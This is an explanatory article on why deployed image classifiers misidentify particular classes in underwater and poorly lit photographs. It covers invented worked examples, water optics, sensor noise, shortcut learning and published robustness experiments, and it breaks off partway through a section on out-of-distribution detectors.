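# Class-specific errors from underwater and poorly lit photographs in deployed image classifiers

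## How underwater and poorly lit photographs differ from training images

An image classifier is a program that gives each photograph one label from a fixed list. It learns from photographs that people have already labeled, which are often clearer and better lit than the ones it classifies in use. This difference can raise the error rate for one kind of subject and barely change it for the others.

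In an invented example, a service labels the animals in its users' photographs as dog, fish or sea turtle. Most of the turtles in its training images were on beaches, and most of the fish were on reefs or in aquaria. Some months after launch, several diving clubs join, and their members complain that the service keeps labelling their turtles as fish. The developers check overall accuracy, the share of all photographs that receive the right label. It has fallen from 97.0% at launch to 95.9%, a drop that hardly suggests a fault.

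### Reading the errors class by class

The classifier outputs one score per label for every photograph. The scores add up to 1, and the service displays the label with the highest score. A photograph of a turtle in cloudy water might score 0.80 for fish, 0.15 for sea turtle and 0.05 for dog. The scores are only relative to each other, so the service displays a label even for a nearly black frame.

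Suppose the developers check 10,000 recent photographs by hand and count how often each true class received each label. The resulting table is a confusion matrix:

| True class | Labelled dog | Labelled fish | Labelled sea turtle | Total | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 6,860 | 130 | 10 | 7,000 | 98% |
| Fish | 120 | 2,660 | 20 | 2,800 | 95% |
| Sea turtle | 8 | 122 | 70 | 200 | 35% |
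| **Precision** | 98% | 91% | 70% | | |

Recall is calculated along a row of the confusion matrix. The classifier correctly labelled 70 of the 200 turtle photographs, so its recall for turtles is 35%. Precision is calculated down a column. Of the 100 photographs labelled sea turtle, 70 show one, so precision is 70%. A developer who checked only those 100 photographs would find 30 mistakes but miss the 130 turtles that the classifier labelled as something else.

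The problem barely shows in overall accuracy, which weights each class by its number of photographs, because turtles make up only 2% of the total. If the classifier missed every turtle, overall accuracy would still be 95.2%. Balanced accuracy is the plain average of the three classes' recalls, so turtles count for a third of it. It has fallen from 91% at launch to 76%. The decline in overall accuracy is also hard to detect in a small sample. A random sample of 500 photographs a month would include about ten turtles, and the standard error on overall accuracy would be about 0.9 percentage points, nearly as large as the whole decline.

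The turtle row combines two groups. Of the 200 turtles, 40 were out of the water, and the classifier identified 38 of them correctly (95%). The other 160 were underwater, and it identified 32 of them correctly (20%). A slice is a group of photographs that share a class, a condition or both. Nearly all the turtle errors (128 of 130) are in the slice of underwater turtles.

### Two kinds of shift from one change in the users

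The photographs have changed since launch, but the classifier has not. The launch test also used 10,000 photographs, but only 100 showed turtles, 20 of them underwater. The classifier got 80 of the 100 right, with the same success rates of 20% on underwater turtles and 95% on the others.

This is called distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, part of the documentation for a set of dataset-checking tools, classifies shifts by factoring the joint probability of an image $X$ and its label $Y$ in two ways. The first is $P(X)P(Y\mid X)$, how often such an image occurs times the probability of the label given the image. The second is $P(Y)P(X\mid Y)$, how common the class is times the probability of the image given the class.

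In covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y\mid X)$ stays fixed: the images look different, but the right label for any given image is what it always was. DataEval gives the example of a vehicle detector trained in clear daylight and then used in heavy fog. In label shift, $P(Y)$ changes while $P(X\mid Y)$ stays fixed: some classes become more or less common, but the images within each class look as before. (There is also concept drift, where the correct label for the same image changes, as it would if the service decided to count freshwater terrapins as sea turtles. Nothing of the kind happened here.)

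The diving clubs changed both how the turtle pictures looked and how many there were, and we can roughly separate the two effects using the launch figures. The classifier missed 20 of the 100 turtles in the launch test. If the number of turtles had stayed at 100 while the underwater share rose from 20% to 80%, it would have missed 65. Doubling the number of turtles as well brings the misses to 130, which doubles the number of users who notice the fall in recall. The change in appearance accounts for the whole of that fall, because recall would have stayed at 80% if turtles had become more common with one in five still underwater.

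Strictly, this case is not label shift, because the images within the turtle class look different from before. DataEval warns that real shifts often combine several kinds. These categories are still useful for identifying which part of the data has changed.

Lighting, water and camera settings affect a photograph before the image file exists. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) treats light and sensor settings as causes of covariate shift in their own right, and points out that the signal the sensor recorded limits what later processing can achieve. How much of a photographed turtle remains in that signal depends on fairly simple physics.

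### What water does to a picture

Water absorbs red light much more strongly than blue. *Ocean Optics Protocols for Satellite Ocean Color Sensor Validation* (Mueller, 2003) lists the absorption of pure water as 0.340 per metre for red light at 650 nanometres and 0.00922 per metre for blue light at 450 nanometres. The fraction of light left after $z$ metres is $e^{-az}$, where $a$ is the absorption. After 2 metres, 51% of the red and 98% of the blue remain, and after 10 metres, 3% of the red and 91% of the blue remain.

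Real seas also contain plankton, dissolved organic matter and other particles, and these change the picture a good deal. Anwar, Li and Porikli (2018), in *Deep Underwater Image Enhancement*, tabulate the fraction of red, green and blue light that survives each metre in ten classes of sea water, a scheme that goes back to the oceanographer Nils Jerlov. Raising their figures to the power of the distance gives, for the two extremes:

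| Water | Distance | Red left | Green left | Blue left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearest open ocean | 2 m | 65% | 92% | 96% |
| Clearest open ocean | 10 m | 11% | 67% | 83% |
| Murkiest coastal water | 2 m | 30% | 21% | 8% |
| Murkiest coastal water | 10 m | 0.3% | 0.04% | under 0.001% |

More red survives here than in the pure-water calculation because the table takes red at 600 nanometres, where water absorbs less. In the murkiest water the order reverses and blue disappears first, as *AquaProbe* (Shovo, Paul and colleagues, 2026) also notes. "Underwater" therefore covers several image conditions. A turtle turns blue over an ocean reef, but in a silty harbour it turns greenish or brown and almost vanishes within a few metres.

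Daylight travels down through the water to the animal and then across to the camera. For a turtle 10 metres down and 2 metres from the diver, the total path is 12 metres. If light fades at the same rate in both directions, about 7% of the red and 80% of the blue survive in the clearest ocean. The table probably overstates how much light reaches the camera. Akkaynak and Treibitz explain in *A Revised Underwater Image Formation Model* that Jerlov's classes are based on how diffuse daylight fades with depth, and that loss along a straight line of sight is generally two to five times greater.

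Absorption explains the colour but not the haze. Particles in the water also scatter daylight into the lens, and this backscatter carries no information about the scene. The standard formula, in the revised form that Akkaynak and Treibitz proposed, adds the two parts:

$$I = J\,e^{-\beta_D z} + V\left(1 - e^{-\beta_B z}\right)$$

- $I$ is the brightness the camera records in one colour channel (red, green or blue). Every other symbol except $z$ also has its own value in each channel.
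- $J$ is the brightness it would record with no water between it and the animal. The loss on the way down from the surface is already in this number.
- $z$ is the distance from camera to animal, not the depth of the dive.
- $\beta_D$ is the rate at which light from the animal fades per metre.
- $V$ is the colour of open water at a great distance, where no scene light is left.
- $\beta_B$ is the rate at which backscatter builds up towards that colour.

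At zero distance the formula returns the animal's own colours, and at a very large distance it returns the colour of the water. In between, it reduces contrast. Suppose a pale patch on the shell has brightness 0.6 in the green channel, a dark patch has 0.2, and distant water has 0.5. In the murkiest coastal water, 21% of the green light gets through at 2 metres. If both terms use the same rate, the patches come out at about 0.52 and 0.44, which reduces the contrast from three to one to 1.2 to one and leaves the shell pattern faint but still present.

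Older versions of the formula used one rate for both terms, as models of fog do. *$\pi$-SUB* (2026), which presents a set of synthetic underwater images, explains why the rates differ. Underwater scattering mostly deflects light by small angles, so much of the light scattered on its way from the animal still enters the lens, and absorption causes most of the loss. Backscatter, however, fades at the combined rate of absorption and scattering. Álvarez-Tuñón and Graßhof (2026), in *Gaussian Splatting Underwater*, add that the error from a single-rate haze model is invisible in grey fog but severe in coloured water. Foggy training pictures are therefore an imperfect substitute for underwater ones, because fog lowers contrast without removing a colour.

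Haze can seriously damage an image without changing its colour. Álvarez-Tuñón and Graßhof used greyscale sequences that a camera had recorded along the same track in increasingly cloudy water, and ran a standard program that works out camera positions by matching small details between frames. The program found the camera's position for 99.5% of frames in clear water, 1.0% at a turbidity of 7 units and none at 12. A classifier that relies on the pattern of a shell would face the same loss of fine texture, but these percentages do not carry over to classifiers, because matching exact points is more fragile than naming an animal.

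The formula assumes a horizontal view and even daylight. Akkaynak and Treibitz show that the effective loss per metre is lower when the camera points up and considerably higher when it points down, as it usually does when a snorkeller photographs a turtle. A diver's lamp violates the assumption of even daylight, because the light moves with the camera and the backscatter is no longer uniform.

### What poor light does to a picture

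Dark photographs are noisier relative to their signal because each pixel collects fewer photons. Photons arrive at random moments, so the number a pixel collects varies by about $\sqrt{S}$ around its average $S$, the rule that *Multitask AET with Orthogonal Tangent Regularity for Dark Object Detection* (2022) uses. The variation is about 100 for an average of 10,000 photons, or 1% of the signal, and about 10 for an average of 100 photons, or 10%. *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (2021) calls this a fundamental limitation that even a perfect sensor cannot avoid.

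Real sensors add noise of their own. Goyal, Lalonde and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Scene Inference under Noise-Blur Dual Corruptions*, combine the sources in a signal-to-noise ratio, which for a still scene is

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{(\phi\,\eta\,t)^2}{\phi\,\eta\,t + \sigma_r^2 + \sigma_d\,t}$$

Here $\phi$ is the number of photons reaching the pixel per second, $\eta$ is the fraction the sensor registers, and $t$ is the exposure time. $\sigma_r^2$ is the noise from reading out the sensor, and $\sigma_d$ is the rate of false counts caused by heat. In good light, the first term in the denominator dominates, and halving the light halves the ratio. In very poor light, the readout noise dominates, and halving the light cuts the ratio to a quarter, so quality falls faster as a scene gets darker.

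A photographer can brighten a picture with three settings, and each has a drawback. Raising the sensitivity, or ISO, amplifies the noise along with the signal. A wider aperture, the opening of the lens, admits more light but keeps less of the scene in focus. A slower shutter speed collects light for longer but blurs anything that moves. If a turtle crosses the frame at 600 pixels per second, an exposure of 1/1000 of a second blurs it by less than one pixel, and an exposure of 1/30 of a second blurs it by 20. Goyal and colleagues call noise and blur "dual corruptions" because changing the exposure to reduce one increases the other.

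In *Learning to See in the Dark*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2018) photographed a room with less than 0.1 lux of light at the camera. A 1/30-second exposure at ISO 8,000 came out essentially black. At ISO 409,600 the scene was discernible but dim, noisy and wrongly coloured. To get clean reference pictures of their dark scenes, they exposed for 10 to 30 seconds from a tripod, so they could photograph only still subjects.

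Brightening a dark photograph afterwards sometimes works. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI*, argues that darkness by itself is not the main difficulty. If the light was weak but even, and the sensor still recorded a sound signal, a simple correction can remove much of the darkness. Correction is harder when too few photons reached the sensor, because multiplying the pixel values multiplies the noise equally. According to *Low-light Image Restoration with Short- and Long-exposure Raw Pairs* (2020), a short exposure brightened to match one 30 times as long has 30 times the noise variance of the longer exposure.

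Rounding and clipping also destroy detail by turning different scenes into identical pixel values. An ordinary JPEG file has 256 brightness levels per channel. If a dark turtle occupies only the lowest 16, brightening the image spreads those levels further apart without creating new ones between them. Strong contrast has a similar effect. When a diver photographs a turtle from below against the bright surface, either the surface is washed out or the turtle is obscured by noise.

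Chen and colleagues trained a network that produces much cleaner pictures from extremely dark exposures, but it works from raw sensor data, which an app that receives JPEG files does not have. Qiu distinguishes detail that the measurement supports from detail that a network fills in because it is typical of its training pictures. Filled-in texture could look convincing but belong to the wrong animal, such as a fish's texture on a turtle.

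Photographs taken at depth have both the colour loss of underwater images and the noise of poorly lit ones. Suppose each colour channel of a pixel would have collected 1,000 photons without the water. After the 12-metre path in the clearest ocean, about 804 photons remain in the blue channel, with a random variation of 3.5%, and about 74 in the red, with a variation of 12%. Correcting the colour multiplies the red signal by more than 13 and increases the grain in that channel by the same factor.

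Covariate shift assumes that $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same, which may not hold when a photograph loses too much detail. While a turtle's outline and shell remain visible, the correct label is fixed and a better classifier could find it. A shapeless blue-green frame could show either a fish or a turtle. If such a frame is equally typical of the service's fish and turtle pictures, the odds that it shows a fish equal the ratio of the two classes, which was 28 to 1 at launch and 14 to 1 after the divers joined. $P(Y\mid X)$ has therefore changed for these frames, though the best guess is still "fish".

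## Why the errors fall on particular classes

Water and darkness degrade photographs of every animal, but the resulting errors often fall mainly on one or two classes. This happens partly because some classes are photographed underwater or in poor light more often than others, and partly because of what the classifier learned from its training images.

### Recall as a weighted average

A class's recall is the average of its recalls in the separate image conditions, weighted by how many of its photographs fall in each:

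$$R_y = \sum_c P(c\mid y)\, r_{y,c}$$

Here $P(c\mid y)$ is the share of class $y$'s photographs that have condition $c$, and $r_{y,c}$ is the recall on those photographs.

A second invented classifier, with a milder problem than the one the diving clubs complained about, has labels for rays as well as sea turtles. Its recall for turtles is 0.95 at the surface and 0.60 underwater. In the test set, 10% of the turtles are underwater, so turtle recall is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.915. In the photographs that arrive in actual use, 80% of the turtles are underwater, so turtle recall is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.67. As in the diving clubs' case, recall within each condition has stayed the same. If turtles make up 5% of all images and recall for the other classes stays at 0.93, overall accuracy falls by about 1.2 points, from 92.9% to 91.7%.

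The fall in turtle recall equals the change in the underwater share times the gap between the two recalls, 0.70 × 0.35 = 0.245. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) proves a general version for any number of groups. The effect of a new mix of groups depends on how far the group shares move, how much the error differs between groups, and whether the mix moves towards the harder groups. If a classifier does equally well in every condition, a change in the mix does not change its overall error.

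This calculation assumes that underwater photographs in production are no harder to classify than those in the test set. If the test turtles were photographed in clear shallows and the new ones in silty harbours, underwater recall might be 0.50, and turtle recall would fall to 0.59. Of the 32.5 points lost, 8 would come from harder photographs and the rest from the change in the mix of photographs.

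Four mechanisms can make one class's recall much lower than the others':

- exposure: the class appears mostly in the bad condition;
- cue loss: the condition removes the visual cue on which the class depends;
- a learned tie: training linked the condition to another class;
- scarcity: the class has few training images in that condition.

### Exposure

Suppose that underwater photography reduces recall from 0.95 to 0.60 for every class. If 90% of fish photographs and 1% of dog photographs are taken underwater, overall recall is 0.635 for fish and about 0.95 for dogs. The difference arises only because a larger share of fish photographs are taken underwater.

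A developer can check for this by recalculating every class's recall for the same mix of conditions. With half of each class underwater, both fish and dogs come out at 0.775 and the gap disappears. Any gap that remains needs another explanation. (The check requires some photographs of each class in each condition, and underwater dogs may be hard to find.)

### Cue loss

Haze removes fine texture before it removes outlines. A classifier that recognises turtles by the pattern of the shell and rays by their flat, wide outline will therefore miss more turtles than rays in the same cloudy water. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier findings that classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, rely mainly on texture, whereas people rely on shape. The paper's example is a hairless cat, which has the shape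 of a cat but wrinkly skin more like an elephant's.

A turtle has an outline too, so it is not obvious why the classifier would fail to use it when the shell pattern fades. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (Modas, 2022) offers a partial explanation, which is that deep networks tend strongly to become insensitive to features that did not help to separate the classes in training. If the shell pattern alone separated the training turtles from everything else, the outline may have gained little influence. This is an extrapolation, because an outline does help to separate turtles from rays. Of the four mechanisms, this one has the weakest support.

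### A learned tie between water and another class

Even when the cue survives, the water itself can count as evidence for the wrong animal. Bayes' rule shows how strong this pull can be. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, use the rule to split a classifier's probability into three factors: the evidence from the subject, the evidence from the condition, and how common the class is. Writing $s$ for what is visible of the animal's shape and $w$ for blue water, the odds of ray against turtle are

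$$\frac{P(\text{ray}\mid s,w)}{P(\text{turtle}\mid s,w)} = \frac{P(s\mid \text{ray})}{P(s\mid \text{turtle})}\times\frac{P(w\mid \text{ray},s)}{P(w\mid \text{turtle},s)}\times\frac{P(\text{ray})}{P(\text{turtle})}$$

Suppose the training set has equal numbers of ray and turtle photographs, with 90% of the ray photographs and 10% of the turtle photographs taken underwater. Suppose also that, within each class, the share taken underwater doesn't depend on the visible shape. Then the last factor is 1 and the middle factor is 0.90/0.10, so blue water alone favours "ray" by 9 to 1.

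In a clear underwater photograph, the animal's shape might favour turtle over ray by 50 to 1. If the water favours ray by 9 to 1, the combined odds are about 5.6 to 1 for turtle, a probability of 85%. If haze weakens the shape evidence to 3 to 1, the combined odds become 3 to 1 for ray, and the classifier labels the picture "ray" although the visible shape still favours turtle.

The 9 to 1 ratio comes from the training set and no longer holds in production, where 80% of turtles are photographed underwater. If 90% of rays still are, blue water now favours "ray" by only 9 to 8. A classifier that used the current ratio would give the hazy turtle a 73% probability of being a turtle. Having more rays than turtles in the training set adds to the bias towards "ray". With four times as many, the water and the class sizes together would favour "ray" by 36 to 1.

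The ray class also loses precision as more turtles are photographed underwater. Suppose 10,000 production photographs include 500 turtles and 300 rays, and the classifier labels 285 of the rays correctly but labels every underwater turtle it misses as "ray". If 10% of the turtles are underwater, there are 20 such errors and ray precision is 93%. If 80% are underwater, there are 160 errors and precision falls to 64%, while ray recall stays at 95%. The number of "ray" labels rises from 305 to 445, which could look like a real increase in rays to someone monitoring only label counts.

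### Whether Bayes' rule explains all of it

Researchers call this kind of error shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines it by splitting the input into a core feature and a spurious one. The spurious feature carries information about the answer that the core feature lacks during training, but carries none in use. A predictor that relies on the spurious feature has learned a shortcut. Photographs of underwater rays and surface turtles, where the spurious feature points to the right label, form what *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) calls the majority group. Underwater turtles and surface rays form the minority group.

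By this definition, using the shortcut makes sense on the training data but later stops working. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) objected in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that models also learn shortcuts when the core feature is enough to determine the label. If a clear photograph is enough to identify the animal, the water adds no information and should get no weight under Bayes' rule. They trained a linear model on 1,000 artificial examples. Each contained one input that always gave the right label, a shortcut with larger values that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and 298 inputs of random noise. The model reached 100% accuracy in training but less than 40% on a test set where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. It had used the shortcut for most training examples and memorised the noise in the exceptions.

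Puli and colleagues blame standard training's tendency to enlarge the margin, the amount by which an example's score clears the boundary between classes. Relying on a shortcut with large numerical values is an easy way to enlarge it. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, replied that this is not the only major cause. They showed that a simplified linear network learns cues faster when large groups of training examples share them. When the examples within each group vary, as photographs do, those cues also keep more influence after training, sometimes even when training penalizes large margins. For the turtle service, this suggests that changing the training formula may not be enough as long as most underwater training pictures show rays.

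Hermann and colleagues trained a standard image network, ResNet-18, on versions of Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures that mostly show waterbirds on water and land birds on land. As they made the background a more reliable guide to the label, accuracy on mismatched pictures fell much further than it would for a statistically optimal classifier, which follows Bayes' rule. Removing the background's colour or reducing its area raised accuracy on those pictures. In another experiment, with coloured circles and squares, the network relied more on the shape that covered more pixels, even when that shape was the less reliable guide. A blue cast covers the whole frame, so it is probably an easy cue to learn. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) offers similar evidence from a set of handwritten digits whose colour matched the label 90% of the time.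 Colour accounted for 25% of all the variation between those images.

Puli and colleagues demonstrated a bias in a linear model, but Hermann and colleagues found linear models almost free of it. Differences in the data may explain this apparent conflict. Puli's examples included hundreds of noise inputs that the model could use to memorise exceptions, while Hermann's artificial data had only two underlying features.

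In the strongest theoretical result so far, *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied a two-layer network trained on a task where the correct label depends on whether two inputs match, while the shortcut is a single input. They proved that the network learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast. Once the shortcut lets the network classify most examples by a comfortable margin, those examples contribute little to further training, so the network hardly learns the true rule. As the number of inputs grows, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority group and 0 on the minority group.

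The proof assumes that the minority's share of the data shrinks towards zero, but the shortcut still suppressed the true rule in a simulation with 100 inputs and a 10% minority, the same split as the rays and turtles. With larger minorities, the network eventually learned the rule but also kept the shortcut. The suppression may be weaker in practice, because these networks started from random values, while a deployed classifier usually starts from a pretrained model that already responds to animal shapes. Yang and colleagues found that larger and more varied pretraining sets consistently improved accuracy on the worst group.

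### How much the surroundings matter in real photographs

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) showed that a commercial service recognised cows in a pasture but missed them on a beach. The paper also tested a classifier trained on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras at ten locations. Its error was 19.06% at those locations and 41.04% at nine new ones in the same region. The overall mix of species was similar, so label shift probably does not explain the increase. Cropping the pictures to the animals reduced the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error at the new locations was still more than twice as high, so scenery outside the crop cannot be the whole cause. Lighting or the type of camera may contribute.

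Evidence on more recent models is mixed. One test is CounterAnimal, which *SwordBench* (2026) describes as a collection of photographs of 45 kinds of animal in common and uncommon surroundings, such as polar bears on grass. CLIP, a foundation model that learned to match images with text, does markedly worse on the photographs with uncommon surroundings. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, dispute that the background is the reason. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easier photographs and 46.6% of the harder ones, but when they located the part of each image that had most influenced the label, background-driven errors were 6.23% and 7.26%. Most errors confused similar species, such as a jaguar with a cheetah. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that for two versions of CLIP, the gaps between easier and harder photographs stayed at about 10%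 and 6% whether or not a masking method isolated the animal.

However, Agarwal and colleagues also used an image editor to give objects from 33 classes twenty new backgrounds each. Accuracy fell by 23.78 points on average, but by more than 50 for some classes and hardly at all for others. The editor may have altered some of the objects too, but a class-specific tie to the background would produce this kind of uneven effect. The two findings are compatible because a background can change a close decision even when the animal has more influence on the score, as in the ray and turtle calculation.

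The underwater evidence is correlational. In *How many labels do you need?*, Saleh and Rahimi Azghadi (2026) compared two models that separated reef photographs with fish from empty ones. They scored how tightly each model's internal features grouped the photographs, on a scale from −1 to 1. A fine-tuned ResNet-50, an older type of network, scored 0.62 for grouping by reef site and 0.17 for grouping by the correct label. The foundation model DINOv2, with light fine-tuning, scored 0.26 and 0.66. Saleh and Rahimi Azghadi conclude that ResNet-50 relied on cues such as the seabed and water clarity. Yet on reef sites left out of training, the two models had almost the same average F1 (a score that combines precision and recall), at 0.63 and 0.64. The grouping shows that the features contain information about the site, but not that this information determined the labels.

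### Scarcity

A classifier can also misidentify a class underwater because its training set has few underwater images of that class. This problem depends on the number of images, whereas a learned association between water and a class depends on proportions. If 10% of 200 training images of turtles are underwater, the classifier has 20 examples to learn from. If 10% of 200,000 are underwater, it has 20,000, but the 9 to 1 bias towards "ray" is the same.

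Underwater pictures of other classes can partly make up for a class's lack of them. *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (2020) found that training on more combinations of object and viewpoint improved accuracy on unseen combinations, even with the same total number of images. *Three approaches to facilitate DNN generalization to objects in out-of-distribution orientations* (2021) extended such tests to lighting, with photographs of household objects taken by a robotic arm under five kinds of illumination. Accuracy on unseen combinations dropped sharply when training covered few combinations. Variety in one factor helps less with changes in another. In most comparisons in *Improving generalization by mimicking the human visual diet* (2022), accuracy fell by 10% or more when training varied one factor, such as viewpoint, and the test varied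 another, such as light. Thousands of photographs of turtles on beaches, taken from every angle, may therefore do little to help a classifier recognize turtles in blue water.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

Separate confusion matrices for surface and underwater photographs give the first clues, and a simple test can follow.

| Mechanism | Pattern in the errors | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | All classes have similar recall underwater | Recalculate recall with the same mix of conditions for every class |
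| Cue loss | Turtles become whatever looks similar without the shell pattern, including in blurred surface photographs | Blur surface photographs of every class without changing their colour |
| Learned tie | Underwater turtles become "ray", and surface rays become "turtle" | Swap the backgrounds, or reweight the training rays so that underwater ones count for 10% of the class |
| Scarcity | Underwater turtles scatter over several labels | Add underwater turtles and rays in the existing proportions |

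Errors on rays photographed at the surface are especially useful evidence, because a learned tie between a class and its background works in both directions, while the loss of visual cues does not explain these errors. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) bases a test on this principle. In training, each animal appears against only one kind of background, such as snow or grass, and most of the test pictures reverse the pairings.

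Another test is to keep the network's features and retrain only its final layer on a balanced set of images. If recall recovers, the features contained the necessary information and the final layer was weighting it badly. Yang and colleagues tried this across 12 datasets. Worst-group accuracy rose by 8.1 points where the main problem was a spurious correlation, but did not change where the main problem was a rare condition. Precision needs checking too, because their models with better worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on the worst class.

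A classifier may still associate a class with underwater or poorly lit scenes even if retraining its final layer fails to correct the errors. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that shortcuts are spread through the whole network, and that the deeper layers contribute mostly by losing the core feature. Retraining the final layer cannot restore information that earlier layers have discarded.

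Scarce examples and ties between a class and its usual background are often hard to separate as causes of error, because the same missing photographs produce both. Yang and colleagues count 56 images in the smallest group of Waterbirds, out of 4,795 in training. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) raised worst-group accuracy on that dataset from 57.3% to 80.8% by rebalancing the existing images, and using true group labels gave 85.8%. Much of the failure therefore came from imbalance in the training set, but the remaining errors could reflect either too few examples or a tie that rebalancing did not fully remove.

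Mechanisms can also interact so that an error can't be divided into a share for each. In the ray and turtle calculation, the odds favor the right label, turtle, by 5.6 to 1 with the tie alone and by 3 to 1 with haze alone. The classifier gets the photograph wrong only when both are present.

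## Experiments that change the light or water and keep the subject the same

Photographs of turtles underwater and on beaches usually differ in distance, pose and camera as well as water, so low recall underwater does not prove that the water caused it. Researchers can settle the question by changing only the image condition for a fixed set of subjects and comparing the classifier's labels before and after. If every class goes through the same change, any gap that opens between classes cannot be due to some classes being photographed in that condition more often than others.

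### Corruption added by software

The simplest way to run such an experiment is to alter the image files. In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published ImageNet-C, a test set of ImageNet photographs to which software had added noise, blur, fog, brightness changes and other corruptions at several levels of severity. They made a similar set, CIFAR-10-C, from CIFAR-10, which contains very small photographs in ten classes.

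In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020), Benz, Zhang and colleagues examined each class of CIFAR-10-C separately. They trained a ResNet-56 on clean photographs, with equal numbers from each class, and tested it on the corrupted ones. Its average accuracy was 93.7% on clean photographs, 91.9% after brightness changes, 75.0% after contrast changes and 41.6% after Gaussian noise, which randomly alters every pixel. (The paper prints eight averages for nine conditions, so these pairings assume that the missing figure belongs later in the list.) The small effect of brightness fits Qiu's argument that darkness alone is not the main difficulty.

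The class with the lowest accuracy depended on the condition. Cats usually had the lowest accuracy on clean photographs, and they also did worst under adversarial changes, which are small alterations computed to make a classifier fail. Dogs did worst under most of the everyday corruptions, and by a clear margin under frost and pixelation. A developer who had tested only clean photographs would have expected cats to do worst under those corruptions too.

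Benz and colleagues suggest that a network does badly on a class when another class resembles it. On clean photographs, their network mistook cats for dogs about as often as dogs for cats, and different network designs had trouble with nearly the same classes. Resemblance explains why networks do badly on both cats and dogs, but not why corruption changes which of the two has the worst result.

With Gaussian noise, by contrast, accuracy on class 7 ("frog" in the dataset's usual order) was very high, because the network labelled many noisy pictures of other things as frogs. Class sizes can't be the reason, since the training set had equal numbers of every class. The network may have linked speckled texture to frogs, but that is a guess. The invented turtle service had the same problem with its "ray" label, which kept high recall but lost precision.

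### Photographing a screen in a dark room

In 2024 Baek and colleagues used a real camera instead of altering existing image files. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each of 200 classes, on a large screen in a blacked-out room. They photographed each image repeatedly, with two ceiling lamps on and then off.

Half of the 2,000 images formed the test set. The camera photographed each of these at 27 manual settings, which combined three sensitivities (ISO 250, 2,000 and 16,000), three shutter speeds (1/4, 1/60 and 1/1000 of a second) and three apertures. It also took five shots on auto exposure, which sets all three. It photographed the other half at 64 manual settings. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs in which the subject and framing stay the same while the light and camera settings vary.

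The table gives the accuracy of six of the tested classifiers. "Best setting" is the manual setting that gave the highest accuracy on the test photographs.

| Model | Parameters | Original files | Auto exposure | Average manual setting | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| ResNet-50 with more training data and digital corruption | 26 million | 87.0% | 53.3% | 61.4% | 84.0% |
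| EfficientNet-B0 | 5 million | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| SwinV2-B | 88 million | 92.0% | 60.1% | 65.6% | 89.0% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 632 million | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2-g | 1.1 billion | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

ResNet-50 lost 54 points between the original files and the auto-exposure photographs. It lost only 6 at the best setting, so photographing a screen did little harm in itself, and the other 48 points came from the exposure.

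The lamps had a much smaller effect. With auto exposure, ResNet-50 scored 34.4% with the lamps on and 30.0% with them off. Across four models, the lamps changed accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 points with auto exposure and by up to 18.2 points at some manual settings. A screen gives off its own light, which limits the lamps' effect, so ImageNet-ES is better evidence about exposure than about dark surroundings.

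A developer might not be able to tell by eye which photographs will cause errors. Some of the pictures that ResNet-50 classified best looked so pale that people would struggle to see the subject, while the subject was easy to see in some pictures from the worst settings.

The largest DINOv2 model kept 84.3% on auto exposure, but it differs from ResNet-50 in size, design and training data, so the comparison does not show which of these helped. A better exposure could also make up for a smaller model. EfficientNet-B0 at its best setting beat OpenCLIP-h using auto exposure, although OpenCLIP-h has about 120 times as many parameters.

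### Digital corruption as training material

Baek and colleagues tested whether altering training images in software could prepare a classifier for poor exposure without new photographs. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 on the original files of the 1,000 images outside the test set. With only cropping, resizing and flipping, it scored 51.0% on ImageNet-C and 49.6% on ImageNet-ES. When they added simple colour changes, along with AugMix and DeepAugment, two methods that generate heavily altered copies of the training images, the ImageNet-C score rose to 57.4% but the ImageNet-ES score fell to 49.1%.

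Training on real photographs worked better. When the researchers replaced half of the training images with photographs from the dark room, again with only cropping, resizing and flipping, accuracy rose to 55.8% on ImageNet-ES and did not fall on the original files. The training and test photographs showed different images but were taken in the same room with the same screen and camera, so the gain might be smaller for a classifier that receives pictures from many phones.

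Digital corruption may still help against bad exposure, despite this result. The ResNet-50 in the second row of the table, trained with the same two methods, scored 61.4% over the manual settings, compared with 50.2% for the plain version. It had also trained on a much larger set of images, which could account for the difference. The 1,000 images used for fine-tuning may have been too few for the altered copies to help.

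### Confidence against newer detectors

An out-of-distribution detector scores each image by how much it differs from the training data, so that a system can set unfamiliar images aside. Baek and colleagues tried five such scores with EfficientNet-B0. With a useful score, the system would accept the photographs the classifier labelled correctly and reject the others.

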